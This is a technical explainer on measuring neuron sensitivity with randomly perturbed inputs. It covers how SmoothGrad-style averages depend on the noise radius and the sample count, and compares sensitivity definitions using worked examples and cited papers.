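# Estimating neuron sensitivity from randomly perturbed inputs: how to choose the number of samples and the size of the perturbation

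## How random perturbations measure a neuron's response

Random input perturbation measures how strongly one part of a neural network reacts to changes in the network's input. A researcher adds random noise to an input, such as a photograph, runs the network on the noisy copy and records the result. The result varies from one noisy copy to the next, so the researcher averages over a few dozen. These averages help people see which pixels influenced an image classifier, find the neurons in a language model that react most to noise, and check whether a model's output stays stable when its inputs contain errors. The method takes only a few lines of code, but its result depends on the size of the noise and the number of noisy copies, both of which the researcher has to choose.

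### A neuron and its gradient

A neuron is one unit of a network, and its activation is a single number. Typically the unit multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. One popular choice, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron deep inside the network takes its inputs from other neurons, but those depend on the network's original input, so we can write the activation as a function a(x), where x is that original input, a list of d numbers. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. A class score, such as the number an image classifier computes for "gazelle", is also a function of x, and researchers measure its sensitivity in the same way.

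The gradient of a at x is a list of d slopes, one for each coordinate of the input. Each slope is the change in activation per unit of change in that coordinate, provided the change is tiny. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes all d slopes in one backward pass. The gradient is an obvious first measure of sensitivity because it takes little compute and is exact at x.

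However, the gradient describes the neuron's response only at the point x. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), which introduced averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, discusses two ways a single gradient can mislead. One is saturation: a feature may have a strong effect overall but a small slope locally. Take a neuron with an S-shaped activation function (the logistic sigmoid) whose weighted sum is 6. Its activation is 0.998 and its slope is about 0.0025. Going by the slope, lowering the sum from 6 to 0 should reduce the activation by about 0.015, but the activation actually drops to 0.5.

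The other problem is that slopes can change sharply over very short distances. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and changes abruptly at the edges. Smilkov and colleagues gradually moved an image along a straight line towards a noisy copy, with noise so faint (a standard deviation of 0.01) that a person could not tell the original from the copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed significantly, even relative to the largest slope in the whole gradient.

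Such jumps would explain why maps of pixel-by-pixel gradients look speckled. Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, still describes these maps as "often noisy and unstable". But the explanation remains a conjecture. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the speckle might be accurate, because the scattered pixels might really matter to the network's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also leaves this possibility open, though it adopts the averaging method.

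### The procedure

The basic recipe has five steps:

1. Choose a radius σ and a sample count n.
2. Draw n noise vectors u₁, …, uₙ. Each has d coordinates, and each coordinate is an independent random number from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).
3. Form the n perturbed inputs x + σu₁, …, x + σuₙ.
4. Run the network on each of them and record a reading, either the gradient of a at the perturbed input or the change in activation relative to the clean input x.
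5. Average the n readings.

In symbols, the two most common averages are

average gradient = (1/n) Σ ∇a(x + σuᵢ)

average absolute change = (1/n) Σ |a(x + σuᵢ) − a(x)|

SmoothGrad uses the first formula. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the second to rank the neurons of language models, with 100 noisy copies of one text. Without the absolute value in the second formula, the changes in activation would largely cancel. Most neurons respond almost linearly near x, so noise in one direction raises the activation about as much as noise in the opposite direction lowers it.

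The radius is the size of the perturbation. For Gaussian noise, it is σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. Some researchers instead draw points from a ball around x, and then it is the ball's radius r. The sample count n is the number of perturbed inputs for each original input. Computation grows in proportion to n, since measuring activation changes takes n forward passes, and measuring gradients also takes n backward passes.

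### How far the noise moves the input

Noise with a radius of σ = 0.15 shifts a typical colour value by about 0.12 on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A person sees this as grain over a recognisable picture. The noise shifts all 150,528 values in the image at once, so the total change is large even though each shift is small.

By Pythagoras, the squared length of σu is σ²(u₁² + … + u_d²), where u₁ to u_d are the coordinates of a single noise vector. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared length averages σ²d, and the typical length is σ√d. For the photograph, this is 0.15 × 388, or about 58 units. The lengths hardly vary, because so many independent coordinates contribute to the sum. Their standard deviation is roughly σ/√2, here 0.11, so practically every noisy copy lies between 57.8 and 58.6 units from the original. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified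 Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Gaussian noise in many dimensions puts almost no points near its centre. The noisy copies therefore lie roughly on a shell around x, rather than in a cloud that is densest around x, as they would in two dimensions.

Along any one fixed direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only σ. If the neuron's response is linear with gradient g, the noise changes its activation by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. A step of 58 units along the gradient, the same length as the noise vector, would change the activation by 388 times that standard deviation. The noise has a much smaller effect because nearly all of it is perpendicular to the gradient, and movement in those directions doesn't change the activation.

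### Why radii from different papers do not compare

Cohen and colleagues use Gaussian noise for a different purpose, to build classifiers whose predictions provably cannot change within a certain distance of the input. Their ImageNet results list a guaranteed distance of 1.0 next to a noise level of σ = 0.50. The guaranteed distance is a total length, which would allow a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel or 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. The noise level is a standard deviation per coordinate. Noise at that level has a total length of about 194, so calling both numbers "the radius" would lead to an error of a factor of nearly 200.

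An even starker case comes from two papers on language models, where the same noise strength, α = 5, produces perturbations of very different sizes. Both papers add noise to a text's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens (words or pieces of words) inside the model. Qin and colleagues use α as the standard deviation of the noise in every coordinate. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which adds noise to improve training, draws the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens and d is the number of coordinates in each token's embedding. This scaling keeps the total length of the noise at about α/√3, or 2.9, however long the text is. For a text of 30 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token, the noise of Qin and colleagues has a length of about 1,750, which is about 600 times as large.

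Most conventions translate into one another with a little arithmetic:

| How the paper states the radius | Standard deviation per coordinate | Typical total length |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ | σ | σ√d |
| Gaussian noise, a fraction q of the input range R | qR | qR√d |
| Gaussian noise, k times each feature's own standard deviation sⱼ | k·sⱼ | k√(s₁² + … + s_d²) |
| Uniform noise between −b and b | b/√3 | b√(d/3) |
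| Uniform draws from a ball of radius r | about r/√d | about r |

Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a fraction of the input range, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* does the same, with σ between 5% and 20% of the range. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, scale the noise to each feature's own standard deviation, which makes sense for medical records where one column holds ages and another holds blood pressures. They also perturb each value only with probability p. At p = 0.25, the lowest setting they try, the typical total length of the perturbation is half of what the table gives. Uniform noise between −b and b has variance b²/3, which Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) use for their own conversion in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. With b = 0.15, its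 standard deviation is smaller than that of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15 by a factor of 1.7.

A radius set in units of the data's spread can also be large. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) sets σ to the dataset's standard deviation for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, but to 1,000 times the dataset's standard deviation for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Noise that large leaves no trace of the original digit. This suited the experiment, which aimed to copy a model from its explanations, but it would be useless for learning how a neuron behaves near a particular digit.

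The table does not correct for preprocessing, which can change the effective size of the noise. Many image pipelines divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, roughly 0.225 for ImageNet, before the network receives the image. Noise with σ = 0.15 added after that step is equivalent to noise with σ = 0.034 on the original 0 to 1 scale. Cohen and colleagues had to match the preprocessing of the earlier work they were testing against, so they warn that some of the radii in their paper are not comparable with the others.

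The same σ can obscure one image much more than another, even when the units are identical. Cohen and colleagues show a hummingbird at two resolutions, both with σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to make out at 224 by 224 pixels but not at 56 by 56, although the noise vector in the smaller image is only a quarter as long. The eye (or a network) can average neighbouring pixels in the larger image. Averaging blocks of four by four pixels shrinks it to the size of the smaller one and cuts the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.125, while preserving most of the bird. Readers therefore need the image size, the input scale and the point at which the noise enters to interpret a reported σ.

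### What the average estimates, and how wrong it can be

An average over a finite number of random draws is an estimate. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses separate symbols for the average gradient over a finite set of noisy inputs and the expected gradient over the whole noise distribution. The target quantity is the exact value that a researcher wants to estimate. It may be the value that the average would reach with infinitely many samples, or something else, such as the gradient at x.

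A small example makes the difference concrete. Take a single ReLU neuron with one input, a(x) = max(0, x), at the point x = 0.1. The radius is σ = 0.1 and the sample count is five. Suppose the random number generator returns the values of u in the second column:

| Draw | u | Perturbed input | Activation | Gradient | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.03 |
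| 2 | −0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −1.4 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Average | | | | 0.8 | 0.064 |

The average gradient is 0.8. To judge this estimate, suppose first that the target is the gradient at x itself, which is exactly 1. Each reading is 1 if u exceeds −1, which happens with probability 0.841, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the average is therefore 0.841 for any number of samples. The bias is the expected value minus the target, here 0.841 − 1 = −0.159.

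The variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and its expected value over repeated runs with fresh noise. For a single reading it is 0.841 × 0.159 = 0.134. Averaging n independent readings divides the variance by n, so for five readings it is 0.027. The square root of that, 0.16, is the standard deviation of the average, called the standard error. It falls as one over the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

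Bias and variance combine in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the target:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The error is the sum of two differences, one between the estimate and its expected value and the other between that expected value and the target. When we square this sum and take the average, the cross term is zero, which leaves the averages of the two squares. In the example these are 0.025 and 0.027, for a total of 0.052.

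Now raise the sample count from 5 to 500. The variance shrinks a hundredfold, to 0.0003, but the squared bias stays at 0.025, so a hundred times the work has only about halved the mean squared error. If the target quantity is instead the expected gradient under the noise, 0.841, then the bias is zero from the start, and the same 500 samples cut the mean squared error by a factor of one hundred. Neither the neuron nor the noise has changed between the two cases. (Image classifiers show a related split: *AdaptGrad* (2024) separates noise in SmoothGrad maps that fades with more samples from noise that does not.)

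A researcher can estimate the standard error from the scatter of the five readings. The usual formula gives 0.2, close to the true 0.16. They can't estimate the bias from these readings alone, because it depends on what they meant to measure. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make a similar point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that assign credit for a prediction to the parts of an input. They count the choice of perturbation distribution among the assumptions that define such a method, since it determines which neighbourhood of x counts as local, and they argue that papers should report it along with the result.

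Anyone who uses the procedure has to choose how far to perturb the input and how many times, and both choices can visibly change a published picture. *SAM* (2020) compared SmoothGrad maps of the same image at 50 samples with maps at 100 to 800 samples, all at σ = 0.15. It reported that the maps of ordinary classifiers were sensitive to the sample count and highly sensitive to σ.

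## The different quantities called sensitivity

The ReLU example had two possible targets, the gradient at x and the expected gradient under the noise, and whether the estimate was biased depended on which one the researcher wanted. Published work uses several more, most of them called "sensitivity". Some of these are slopes and others are sizes of change, and they may be averaged over random noise or determined by the single most damaging perturbation. A few measure how the network's output responds to a change in the neuron, with the input held fixed. A neuron can rank first on one measure and last on another, so it makes sense to choose the target before the radius or the sample count.

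### Slopes

The point gradient is ∇a(x), the list of slopes at x with no noise. Its length, ‖∇a(x)‖, is the slope in the steepest direction and gives a single number for ranking neurons. The *Algorithm Descriptions* for Captum, a software library for interpreting networks, list the point gradient as "Neuron Gradient". Smilkov and colleagues call the point gradient of a class score a "sensitivity map".

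The smoothed gradient is the expected gradient under the noise:

smoothed gradient = E[∇a(x + σu)]

E stands for the average over all noise vectors u. SmoothGrad estimates it with the average gradient from the procedure above, (1/n) Σ ∇a(x + σuᵢ). Smilkov and colleagues wanted to smooth the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which means replacing the gradient at x with a weighted average of the gradients at points around x. They estimated that average by sampling because nobody can compute it directly for an input with thousands of coordinates.

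The smoothed gradient of a is also the ordinary gradient of a_σ(x) = E[a(x + σu)], the average activation over all noisy copies of x. This is because, for the activation functions in this report, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. The smoothed gradient therefore measures how the average activation would change if all the noisy copies shifted by the same small amount.

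The slopes keep their signs, so they can cancel. If the slope is +3 at half of the noisy copies and −3 at the other half, the smoothed gradient is zero. Captum's Noise Tunnel tool offers SmoothGrad and two alternatives, the mean of the squared gradients and the variance of the gradients, which would both be nonzero in this case.

### Sizes of change

Other targets compare activations and don't involve gradients. The mean absolute response is

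mean absolute response = E|a(x + σu) − a(x)|

One quantity called sensitivity is the average distance that noise of a given radius moves a neuron's activation, in the activation's units. Qin and colleagues estimate this quantity by averaging over noisy copies of the input, and they note that the average converges to it as the number of samples grows.

The mean squared response replaces the absolute value with a square:

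mean squared response = E[(a(x + σu) − a(x))²]

Squaring gives more weight to rare, large changes. The square root of the mean squared response is never smaller than the mean absolute response, and the two are equal only if every noisy copy changes the activation by the same amount.

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, use a close relative. They average the changes in all of a network's outputs and take the variance of that average over both inputs and noise. A variance leaves out any shift that all the noisy copies share, since

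mean squared response = variance of the change + (mean change)²

The distinction matters a great deal for a neuron at a peak, where every change is a decrease, but not for a neuron that the noise pushes up as much as down, because its mean change is zero.

The worst-case response is the largest change that any perturbation within the radius can cause:

worst-case response = max |a(x + δ) − a(x)| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

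*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition to compare units in image classifiers with neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Averaging over random noise does not estimate the maximum, which takes different methods to find.

Another definition resembles the mean absolute response but uses adversarial perturbations instead of random ones. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares each clean image with an adversarial example, a copy that an algorithm has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. The paper defines "neuron sensitivity" as the absolute difference in a neuron's activation between the two, averaged over many images with one altered copy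 of each. (Its "neuron" is a whole channel of a convolutional layer, so it also averages over the channel's positions.) The perturbation is chosen to change the network's prediction and need not be the one that changes this neuron's activation most, so the result may be smaller than the neuron's worst-case response.

### What happens when the neuron is nearly linear

If the noise is faint enough, most neurons respond almost linearly, and all of the quantities above then depend only on the gradient and the radius. Suppose that a(x + δ) = a(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient and g·δ is the sum of the products g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d. With δ = σu, the change in activation is

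σ(g₁u₁ + … + g_du_d)

A sum of independent normal numbers is itself normal. This one has mean 0 and variance σ²(g₁² + … + g_d²) = σ²‖g‖², so the change behaves like σ‖g‖z, where z is a single standard normal number. The average of z² is 1. The average of |z| takes one integral:

E|z| = 2 ∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 2/√(2π) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

For a linear neuron, then:

- the point gradient and the smoothed gradient are both g, whatever the radius
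- the mean absolute response is σ√(2/π)‖g‖, or about 0.80σ‖g‖
- the mean squared response is σ²‖g‖²
- the worst-case response is r‖g‖, which a step of length r straight along the gradient produces

*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proves the mean squared result for a linear layer with many outputs, where the sum of all the squared weights replaces ‖g‖².

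These formulas show why a raw response means little without its radius. Take a linear neuron whose gradient has length 2. At σ = 0.05, its mean absolute response is 0.08 and its mean squared response is 0.01. At σ = 0.15, the figures are 0.24 and 0.09, so the same neuron looks three times as sensitive at the larger radius on the first measure and nine times as sensitive on the second. Dividing the absolute response by σ gives 1.6 at both radii, and dividing the squared response by σ² gives 4 at both, so responses from different radii should be compared only after this division.

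Dividing by the noise strength doesn't change the order of neurons within a single ranking, because every neuron's response is divided by the same number. Qin and colleagues don't divide their scores this way, and their ordering of neurons at α = 5 would be the same if they had. But their scores can't be compared with scores from weaker noise. Forouzesh and colleagues divide by the noise variance in a formula that links their measure to a network's error on new data.

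### Three neurons that the quantities rank differently

The quantities differ once a neuron is not linear over the range of the noise. Three small examples show how. Each has a single input, but the same arithmetic applies to a neuron with thousands of inputs that responds to only one direction among them, because the noise along any one direction has standard deviation σ.

The first neuron's activation, a(x) = exp(−50(x − 1)²), has a symmetric peak at the input x = 1. The activation is 1 there and falls to 0.61 if the input moves by 0.1 in either direction.

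The second is saturated at x. Its activation is a(x) = min(1, 2x), again at x = 1. It stays at 1 until the input drops below 0.5. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use this function to show how a gradient can be zero although the output depends on the input. (They print max where the saturation they describe requires min.)

The third is a ReLU just below its threshold, a(x) = max(0, x) at x = −0.05.

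The table gives the exact values at a narrow and a wide radius. For the worst case, r takes the same value as σ.

| Quantity | Radius | Peak | Saturated | ReLU below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point gradient | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.1 | 0 | under 0.000001 | 0.31 |
| Mean absolute response | 0.1 | 0.29 | under 0.000001 | 0.020 |
| Mean squared response | 0.1 | 0.16 | under 0.000001 | 0.0021 |
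| Worst-case response | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Smoothed gradient | 1.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Mean absolute response | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Mean squared response | 1.5 | 0.91 | 2.56 | 1.07 |
| Worst-case response | 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.45 |

The point gradient is zero for all three neurons, so it can't rank them. At the narrow radius, the smoothed gradient ranks the ReLU first and the peak last, while the mean absolute response ranks the peak first, at about 15 times the ReLU's value. The peak neuron's slopes are positive on one side of x and negative on the other, so they cancel exactly. Its changes in activation are all decreases, so they add up. More samples would not help the smoothed gradient, because its correct value for this neuron is zero. The mean squared gradient, one of the Noise Tunnel options, would reveal the neuron, with a value of 19, which corresponds to a typical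 slope of 4.4.

At the wide radius, the absolute and squared responses also rank the neurons differently. The peak neuron's activation can drop by at most 1, because it starts at 1 and can't fall below 0. The saturated neuron's activation drops by 2 for every unit that the input falls below 0.5, so an occasional large draw lowers it by several units. Squaring gives these draws enough weight to move the saturated neuron from second place to first and the peak neuron from first to last. The peak neuron looks even less sensitive when measured by variance. Almost every noisy copy lands far from the peak and reduces the activation from 1 to nearly 0, so nearly all the changes are about the same size, and their variance is only 0.04, compared with a mean squared response of 0.91.

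The saturated neuron also shows that the radius is part of the definition of these quantities. At σ = 0.1, noise must exceed five standard deviations to reach the sloping part, which happens about three times in ten million draws. A researcher who drew a hundred samples would almost certainly record a response of exactly zero. That result would describe the neuron fairly within 0.1 of x but would be misleading about its behaviour over a wider range.

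Dividing by σ can't remove this dependence. The peak neuron's mean absolute response per unit of radius is 2.9 at the narrow radius and 0.62 at the wide one, while the ReLU's rises from 0.20 to 0.38. For a linear neuron, the values at the two radii would be equal. The division corrects for the strength of the noise, and any remaining difference comes from the shape of the neuron's response.

Forouzesh and colleagues found a similar effect of saturation in full-size image classifiers. They compared how well the size of a trained network's output gradients and its response to input noise predicted its error on new images. Before the softmax, the final step that turns class scores into probabilities, the error had a correlation of 0.41 with the gradient measure and 0.65 with the noise response. After the softmax, the correlations fell to 0.12 and 0.38. They explain that a very confident network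 saturates the softmax, so its gradients are tiny even when its answer is wrong. This is the same problem with the gradient as in the second test neuron. The noise response was also more than ten times as fast to compute, since it needs no backward pass. The comparison covers only the accuracy of whole networks, so it doesn't settle which measure is best for a single neuron.

### Measures that correct for scale

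All of these quantities depend on the scale of the activation, which can be arbitrary. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, the network computes the same outputs. But the neuron's gradient, mean absolute response and worst-case response all grow by a factor of 10, and its mean squared response grows by a factor of 100. A ranking of neurons by raw response may therefore partly reflect how training happened to distribute the weights.

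Guo and colleagues divide each neuron's response by the standard deviation of its activation over many clean images. They needed some such normalization because they were comparing spikes per second in a brain with unitless numbers in a network. A value of 1 means that the perturbation changes the neuron's activation about as much as switching between ordinary images does. The tenfold rescaling does not change this ratio.

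Another option is to divide the change by the activation at x. The "noise sensitivity" of Arora and colleagues is the mean squared change divided by the squared size of the clean output, with noise whose standard deviation per coordinate equals the length of the input. For a single linear neuron without a bias, this equals 1/cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. The minimum is 1, when the input points in the same direction as the weights. When the input is almost perpendicular to the weights, the clean activation is close to zero, so the noise sensitivity is very large.

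Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, make both sides relative:

κ = (‖δ_y‖/‖y‖) / (‖δ_x‖/‖x‖)

Here y is the output, δ_x is the change in the input and δ_y is the resulting change in the output. κ is a version of the condition number from numerical analysis, which describes how much a calculation magnifies errors. If κ is 100, an input error of 0.1% becomes an output error of 10%. They wanted to know how many bits a computer needs to store a network's inputs safely, so relative errors were the natural choice. They estimate the largest κ over all inputs by computing κ for many images and perturbations.

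In their tests on two image classifiers, adversarial perturbations gave an average κ of about 102 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19. Random perturbations of the same length gave averages below 2 and about 3. The gap would be even larger for a single linear neuron, a factor of hundreds, as in the earlier photograph example. It is smaller here partly because the output is a long list of class scores, each with its own gradient, so random noise can affect the output along more directions. Their adversarial method also looked for the smallest change that flips the predicted class, which isn't necessarily the change that moves the scores furthest.

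Dividing by the clean output fails when that output is zero. Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge that their maximum can't be computed exactly unless the output stays away from zero. This is a serious limitation for individual ReLU neurons. The third test neuron has an activation of 0 at x, so both κ and the noise sensitivity are undefined for it, even though moderate noise activates it. Such neurons are common. Arora and colleagues observe that a little under half of the ReLUs in each layer are active on a typical training input. Dividing by the spread over many images still works for the inactive neurons, provided that each is active on some of those images.

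### How the output responds to a neuron

So far, "sensitivity" has meant how much a neuron's activation changes when the researcher changes the input. It can also mean how much the network's output changes when the researcher changes the neuron's activation. In Captum, "neuron attribution" measures the effect of input features on a neuron, and "layer attribution" measures the effect of a layer's neurons on the output.

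An example of the second kind is the neuron empirical gradient, which Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2025) measured in seven language models in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*. They gave a model a prompt, such as a question about the capital of Japan, shifted one neuron's activation in steps of 0.2 between −10 and +10, and recorded the probability of the correct answer, "Tokyo", at each step. They fitted a straight line through the origin to the changes in probability, and its slope is the neuron's empirical gradient for that prompt and answer. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the gradient doesn't measure how the neuron reacts to noise in the prompt.

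Zhao and colleagues counted a neuron as linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. By this test, at least 92% of the sampled neurons were linear in six of the models, but 65% were in Qwen2.5-7B. Increasing a neuron's activation raised the probability of the correct answer for about half of the neurons and lowered it for the rest.

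Measuring one slope takes about a hundred runs of the model, so the gradient from backpropagation was tested as a shortcut. Its size matched that of the measured slope well, with an average correlation of 0.96, but its sign was often wrong. Multiplying the gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation improved the match. It is odd that this correction was needed, because a slope fitted to small shifts should approach the backpropagated gradient, including its sign. The correction would make sense if a positive shift in the experiments moved the activation away from zero, rather than always upwards.

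Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, also perturb the neuron, but they measure the distance to a wrong answer. Their "neuron sensitivity" is the smallest change to a neuron's own output that makes the network misclassify the input:

Δ(i, x) = the smallest |δ| for which adding δ to the output of neuron i changes the predicted class

A high Δ means low sensitivity, the opposite of every other measure in this section. For neurons that feed directly into the class scores, Δ is the predicted class's lead over a rival divided by the neuron's weight to the rival minus its weight to the predicted class. If the lead is 3 and the neuron's weights are 0.5 to the rival and −0.1 to the predicted class, then Δ is 3/0.6 = 5, because raising the neuron's output by 5 adds 2.5 to the rival's score and subtracts 0.5 from the predicted class's.

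A realistic input may not be able to raise the neuron by 5. Suri and Evans tested this by searching for small image changes that would push one chosen neuron towards its Δ. In networks trained to resist attacks, the search fooled the classifier less often for neurons with a larger Δ, as they expected. But this pattern did not hold beyond roughly the 400th of 512 neurons. The remaining neurons barely varied across the dataset, so inputs were unlikely to change them by Δ.

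A neuron can therefore respond strongly to the input and have little influence on the output, or the other way round. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes it ten times as responsive to the input, but reduces its empirical gradient to a tenth and increases its Δ tenfold.

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose conductance, which multiplies the slope of the output with respect to the neuron by the slope of the neuron with respect to the input, and adds up these products along a straight line from a neutral input, such as a black image, to x. The factors of 10 cancel in the product. If either slope is zero all along the line, the conductance is zero too. In the saturated example, with 0 as the neutral input, the line passes through the sloping part and the neuron gets a score of 1.

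Dhamdhere and colleagues checked their measure, conductance, by removing filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern) from an image classifier one at a time. Conductance correlated at 0.79 with the resulting drop in the class score, compared with 0.07 for the filter's activation alone. A simpler measure, activation times the output's gradient, reached 0.92, though they argue that removing filters one at a time favours it.

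Qin and colleagues measure the two directions in separate steps. They use the response to input noise only to list candidate neurons, then set those neurons to zero to test whether the language model depends on them.

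## What the radius changes

The measured sensitivity of all three test neurons changed with the radius. For the smoothed gradient, we can work out this effect in detail by treating the noise as a blur.

### The gradient of a blurred neuron

The smoothed gradient is the gradient of the average activation a_σ(x), which is a weighted average of the neuron's activations at inputs around x, with Gaussian weights of width σ. This averaging blurs the neuron's response, just as blurring a photograph replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) base their account of SmoothGrad on this blur in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*. They prove that the sample average converges to the gradient of a_σ, which depends on the shape and width of the noise.

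A wave shows what the blur removes. If a(x) = sin(ωx), where a larger ω means faster oscillation, then

E[sin(ω(x + σu))] = e^(−σ²ω²/2) sin(ωx)

The wave keeps its shape but loses height, and fast waves lose far more than slow ones. At σ = 0.1, a slow wave with ω = 2 keeps 98% of its height, while a fast one with ω = 50 keeps almost none.

This can reverse the order of two inputs. Take a(x₁, x₂) = 0.1 sin(50x₁) + sin(2x₂) at the point where both inputs are zero:

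| σ | Smoothed slope for x₁ | Smoothed slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (point gradient) | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.02 | 3.03 | 2.00 |
| 0.03 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 1.96 |

x₁ has the larger slope up to a radius of about 0.027, and x₂ has the larger slope beyond that. Both rankings are correct. A tiny change to x₁ moves the activation more than an equal change to x₂, but x₁ can never move it more than 0.1 from its starting value, whereas x₂ can move it by 1.

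Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, apply this reasoning to whole networks by treating the network's output as a sum of waves. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency ω, which exaggerates the fast waves, and the noise then suppresses them. The combined factor, ωe^(−σ²ω²/2), is largest at ω = 1/σ, so each radius emphasizes a different band of frequencies. Frequency here means how quickly the output oscillates as a pixel's brightness changes, not how fine the detail is across the image.

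Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against adjusting the radius until the map looks right, because a map made at another radius may contradict it. They show this with maps of squared gradients for an ImageNet classifier, and suggest averaging such maps over many radii. Their formula for squared gradients implies that fast waves fade as σ grows, but that fading applies to ordinary, signed gradients, as in the table. Squared slopes can't cancel, so the mean squared slope of a sine wave settles at half the peak squared slope.

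### The bias for a smooth neuron

For a neuron with a smooth activation function, a Taylor expansion gives the difference between the smoothed gradient and the point gradient. Write gᵢ for the slope along coordinate i and ∂ⱼ for the derivative along coordinate j. The slope at a noisy copy is

gᵢ(x + σu) = gᵢ(x) + σ Σⱼ uⱼ ∂ⱼgᵢ(x) + (σ²/2) Σⱼ Σₖ uⱼuₖ ∂ⱼ∂ₖgᵢ(x) + …

Now average over the noise. The term in σ disappears because each uⱼ averages zero. In the next term, the product uⱼuₖ averages zero when j and k differ and 1 when they are equal, which leaves (σ²/2) Σⱼ ∂ⱼ²gᵢ(x). The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so this sum is the slope, along coordinate i, of the Laplacian Δa = Σⱼ ∂ⱼ²a, the sum of the neuron's second derivatives. Collecting the coordinates gives

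smoothed gradient = ∇a(x) + (σ²/2) ∇Δa(x) + (σ⁴/8) ∇Δ²a(x) + …

where Δ² means taking the Laplacian twice. If the target quantity is the point gradient, everything after ∇a(x) is bias. Doubling a small radius roughly quadruples it.

The leading term of the bias depends on how the curvature changes with the input. With a single input variable, a(x) = x² has the same curvature everywhere, so its smoothed gradient is 2x at any radius and the bias is zero. For a(x) = x³, the smoothed gradient is 3x² + 3σ², so the bias is exactly 3σ².

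If a neuron takes the input directly, its activation is h(z), where h is the activation function, z = w·x + b is the weighted sum and b is a learned constant. The noise gives z a standard deviation of s = σ‖w‖, and the leading term of the bias is (s²/2) h‴(z) w, where h‴ is the third derivative. Both this term and the point gradient are multiples of w, so the radius can change the size of this neuron's gradient but not the relative importance of its inputs. Deeper neurons combine several directions, so the radius can also change the relative importance of the inputs, as it did with the two waves.

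The saturated sigmoid neuron from the beginning, with a weighted sum of 6, shows how far the leading term can be trusted:

| s | Exact smoothed slope | Point slope plus leading term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.0040 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

The slopes are per unit of the weighted sum. The approximation is close at s = 1 but gives only half the true value at s = 3, where the smoothed slope is about ten times the point slope because some noisy copies reach the steep part of the curve.

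Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, derived the full series, with a bound on the error from cutting it short. They concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all, because the series consists of the point gradient plus higher derivatives, with no separate smoothing term. But the series as a whole is the smoothing. For the wave sin(ωx), each Laplacian multiplies the gradient by −ω², so the series is

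ω cos(ωx) × (1 − σ²ω²/2 + σ⁴ω⁴/8 − …) = ω cos(ωx) × e^(−σ²ω²/2)

which is the flattened wave from before.

Seo and colleagues also found that the variance of the gradients, one of the Noise Tunnel options, doesn't depend on the point gradient. This holds for smooth neurons, since adding the same slope everywhere shifts all the gradients equally, so their variance stays the same. At small radii the variance grows in proportion to σ².

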